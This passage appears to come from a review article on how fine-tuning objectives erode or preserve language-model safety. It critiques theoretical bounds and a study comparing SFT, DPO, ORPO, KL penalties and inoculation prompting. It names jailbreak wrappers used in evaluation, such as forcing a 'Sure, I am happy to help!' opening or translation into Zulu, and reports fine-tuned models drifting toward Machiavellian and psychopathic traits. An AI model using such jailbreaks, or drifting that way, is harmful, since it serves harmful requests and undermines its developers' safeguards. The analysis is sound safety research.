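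This is too optimistic about actual training. The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives task answers to task prompts and safe answers to all others, and it assumes that the network can represent this combination. A large network may well be able to, but because the weights are shared, updates on one kind of prompt affect the other, and training can stop long before reaching the ideal. The safety bound is too pessimistic when the share of refusals is small. With 5% refusals, λ is about 0.053 and the first term is 19 times as large as at λ = 1, yet the telecom models recovered almost fully with even smaller shares.

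The other approach minimises L_domain but keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned weights. The bound on safety is then

safety gap ≤ safety gap before fine-tuning + S × ε

where S measures how sharply the safety loss can change near the aligned weights. If refusals depend heavily on a few directions, as Guo and colleagues found, S is large and only a small ε gives much protection.

The matching bound on the task needs a correction. As printed, it states an improvement of at least ‖g‖² ÷ (2M), where g is the task gradient at the aligned weights and M limits how quickly that gradient changes. This can't hold at ε = 0, because the weights don't move. The proof works only if ε is at least ‖g‖ ÷ M. For a smaller ε, the same argument guarantees an improvement of ε‖g‖ − Mε² ÷ 2, so lowering ε for safety also lowers the guaranteed improvement on the task.

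In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, the weight constraint kept the safety gap small but allowed less learning than the loss constraint. The "safety" data were Orca, a set of general instructions, and the team measured losses rather than refusals, so the experiments test how well the model retains earlier training of any kind. Another reason to doubt weight distance as a target is that Shenfeld and colleagues found it predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

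### Six objectives on the same tasks

In January 2026, researchers published a direct comparison of SFT, conditional training, inoculation prompting, DPO, ORPO and SFT with a KL penalty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K), legal reasoning, cybersecurity and engineering questions, and repeated some runs with Gemma and Qwen models. Every run used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 2. Each run stopped after a fixed number of tokens, which ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 across runs.

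To measure safety, they wrapped harmful StrongREJECT requests in five simple jailbreaks, including an instruction to begin with "Sure, I am happy to help!" and another to translate the request into Zulu before answering.

At small budgets, the attack success rate (ASR) was similar for all six objectives, although accuracy on the task already differed. At larger budgets, models trained with SFT or DPO became more vulnerable as they learned, while ORPO and the KL penalty limited the increase in ASR. At 800,000 tokens on GSM8K, inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy with an ASR of 9.3%, and ORPO reached 60.0% with an ASR of 8.7%.

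The researchers' conclusion that the objective becomes a primary driver of robustness as training grows is stronger than their results support. ORPO's advantage over inoculation is 0.6 points of ASR, much less than the typical difference between random seeds in Cao and colleagues' runs, and it came with a 13.5-point loss of accuracy. Averaged over all budgets, SFT had an ASR of 8.5% on GSM8K, the second lowest of the six, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The average includes the small budgets, where nobody expected a difference, so it doesn't rule out a divergence at the largest budgets. But it doesn't fit the paper's description of inoculation as consistently safer than SFT.

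The methods also differ in their training data. DPO and ORPO used unsafe responses as the rejected half of each pair, while SFT didn't use them at all. Some of ORPO's robustness may come from that extra information rather than its objective. SFT with refusals mixed in would have been a natural baseline, but it isn't among the six methods.

Inoculation may also work differently here than it does on bad data. The researchers added instructions to misbehave to half of the training prompts, while the target responses were ordinary task answers. These examples train the model to ignore requests to misbehave, which is useful against jailbreaks. If this explains the benefit, then the benefit has little to do with making an unwanted trait less surprising, because the data contained no such trait.

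DPO did poorly despite its explicit safety labels. The researchers suggest this is because it lacks the likelihood term that anchors ORPO, which is consistent with the worked example above. However, the DPO loss printed in the paper omits the reference model. If the code omitted it too, the result is weak evidence about standard DPO. The printed KL term also has a problem, because it has a minus sign in a loss that training minimises. The KL-trained models behaved stably, so the code probably had the right sign. It is surprising that the KL penalty had a visible effect, since its coefficient was only 0.001.

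#### Changes in persona

The same researchers asked the models questions that probe for Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits, and measured how likely they were to give answers matching each trait. Most changes were within the margin of error until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. At those budgets, SFT on GSM8K moved the model furthest towards these traits, even though every training answer was correct mathematics. Training on legal reasoning had a smaller effect. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed mostly stable.

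Inoculation prompting gave almost no protection against this drift, whereas models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty barely drifted. The persona questions don't resemble the misbehaviour named in the inoculation instructions. A KL penalty doesn't require anyone to identify the problem in advance, which may be why it helped. ORPO's result is harder to interpret, because the models trained with it also learned less of the task.

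The researchers recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no extra data and kept accuracy close to that of SFT. This suits developers concerned mainly with known kinds of jailbreak. Their own persona results support using the KL penalty for changes that nobody has thought to describe.
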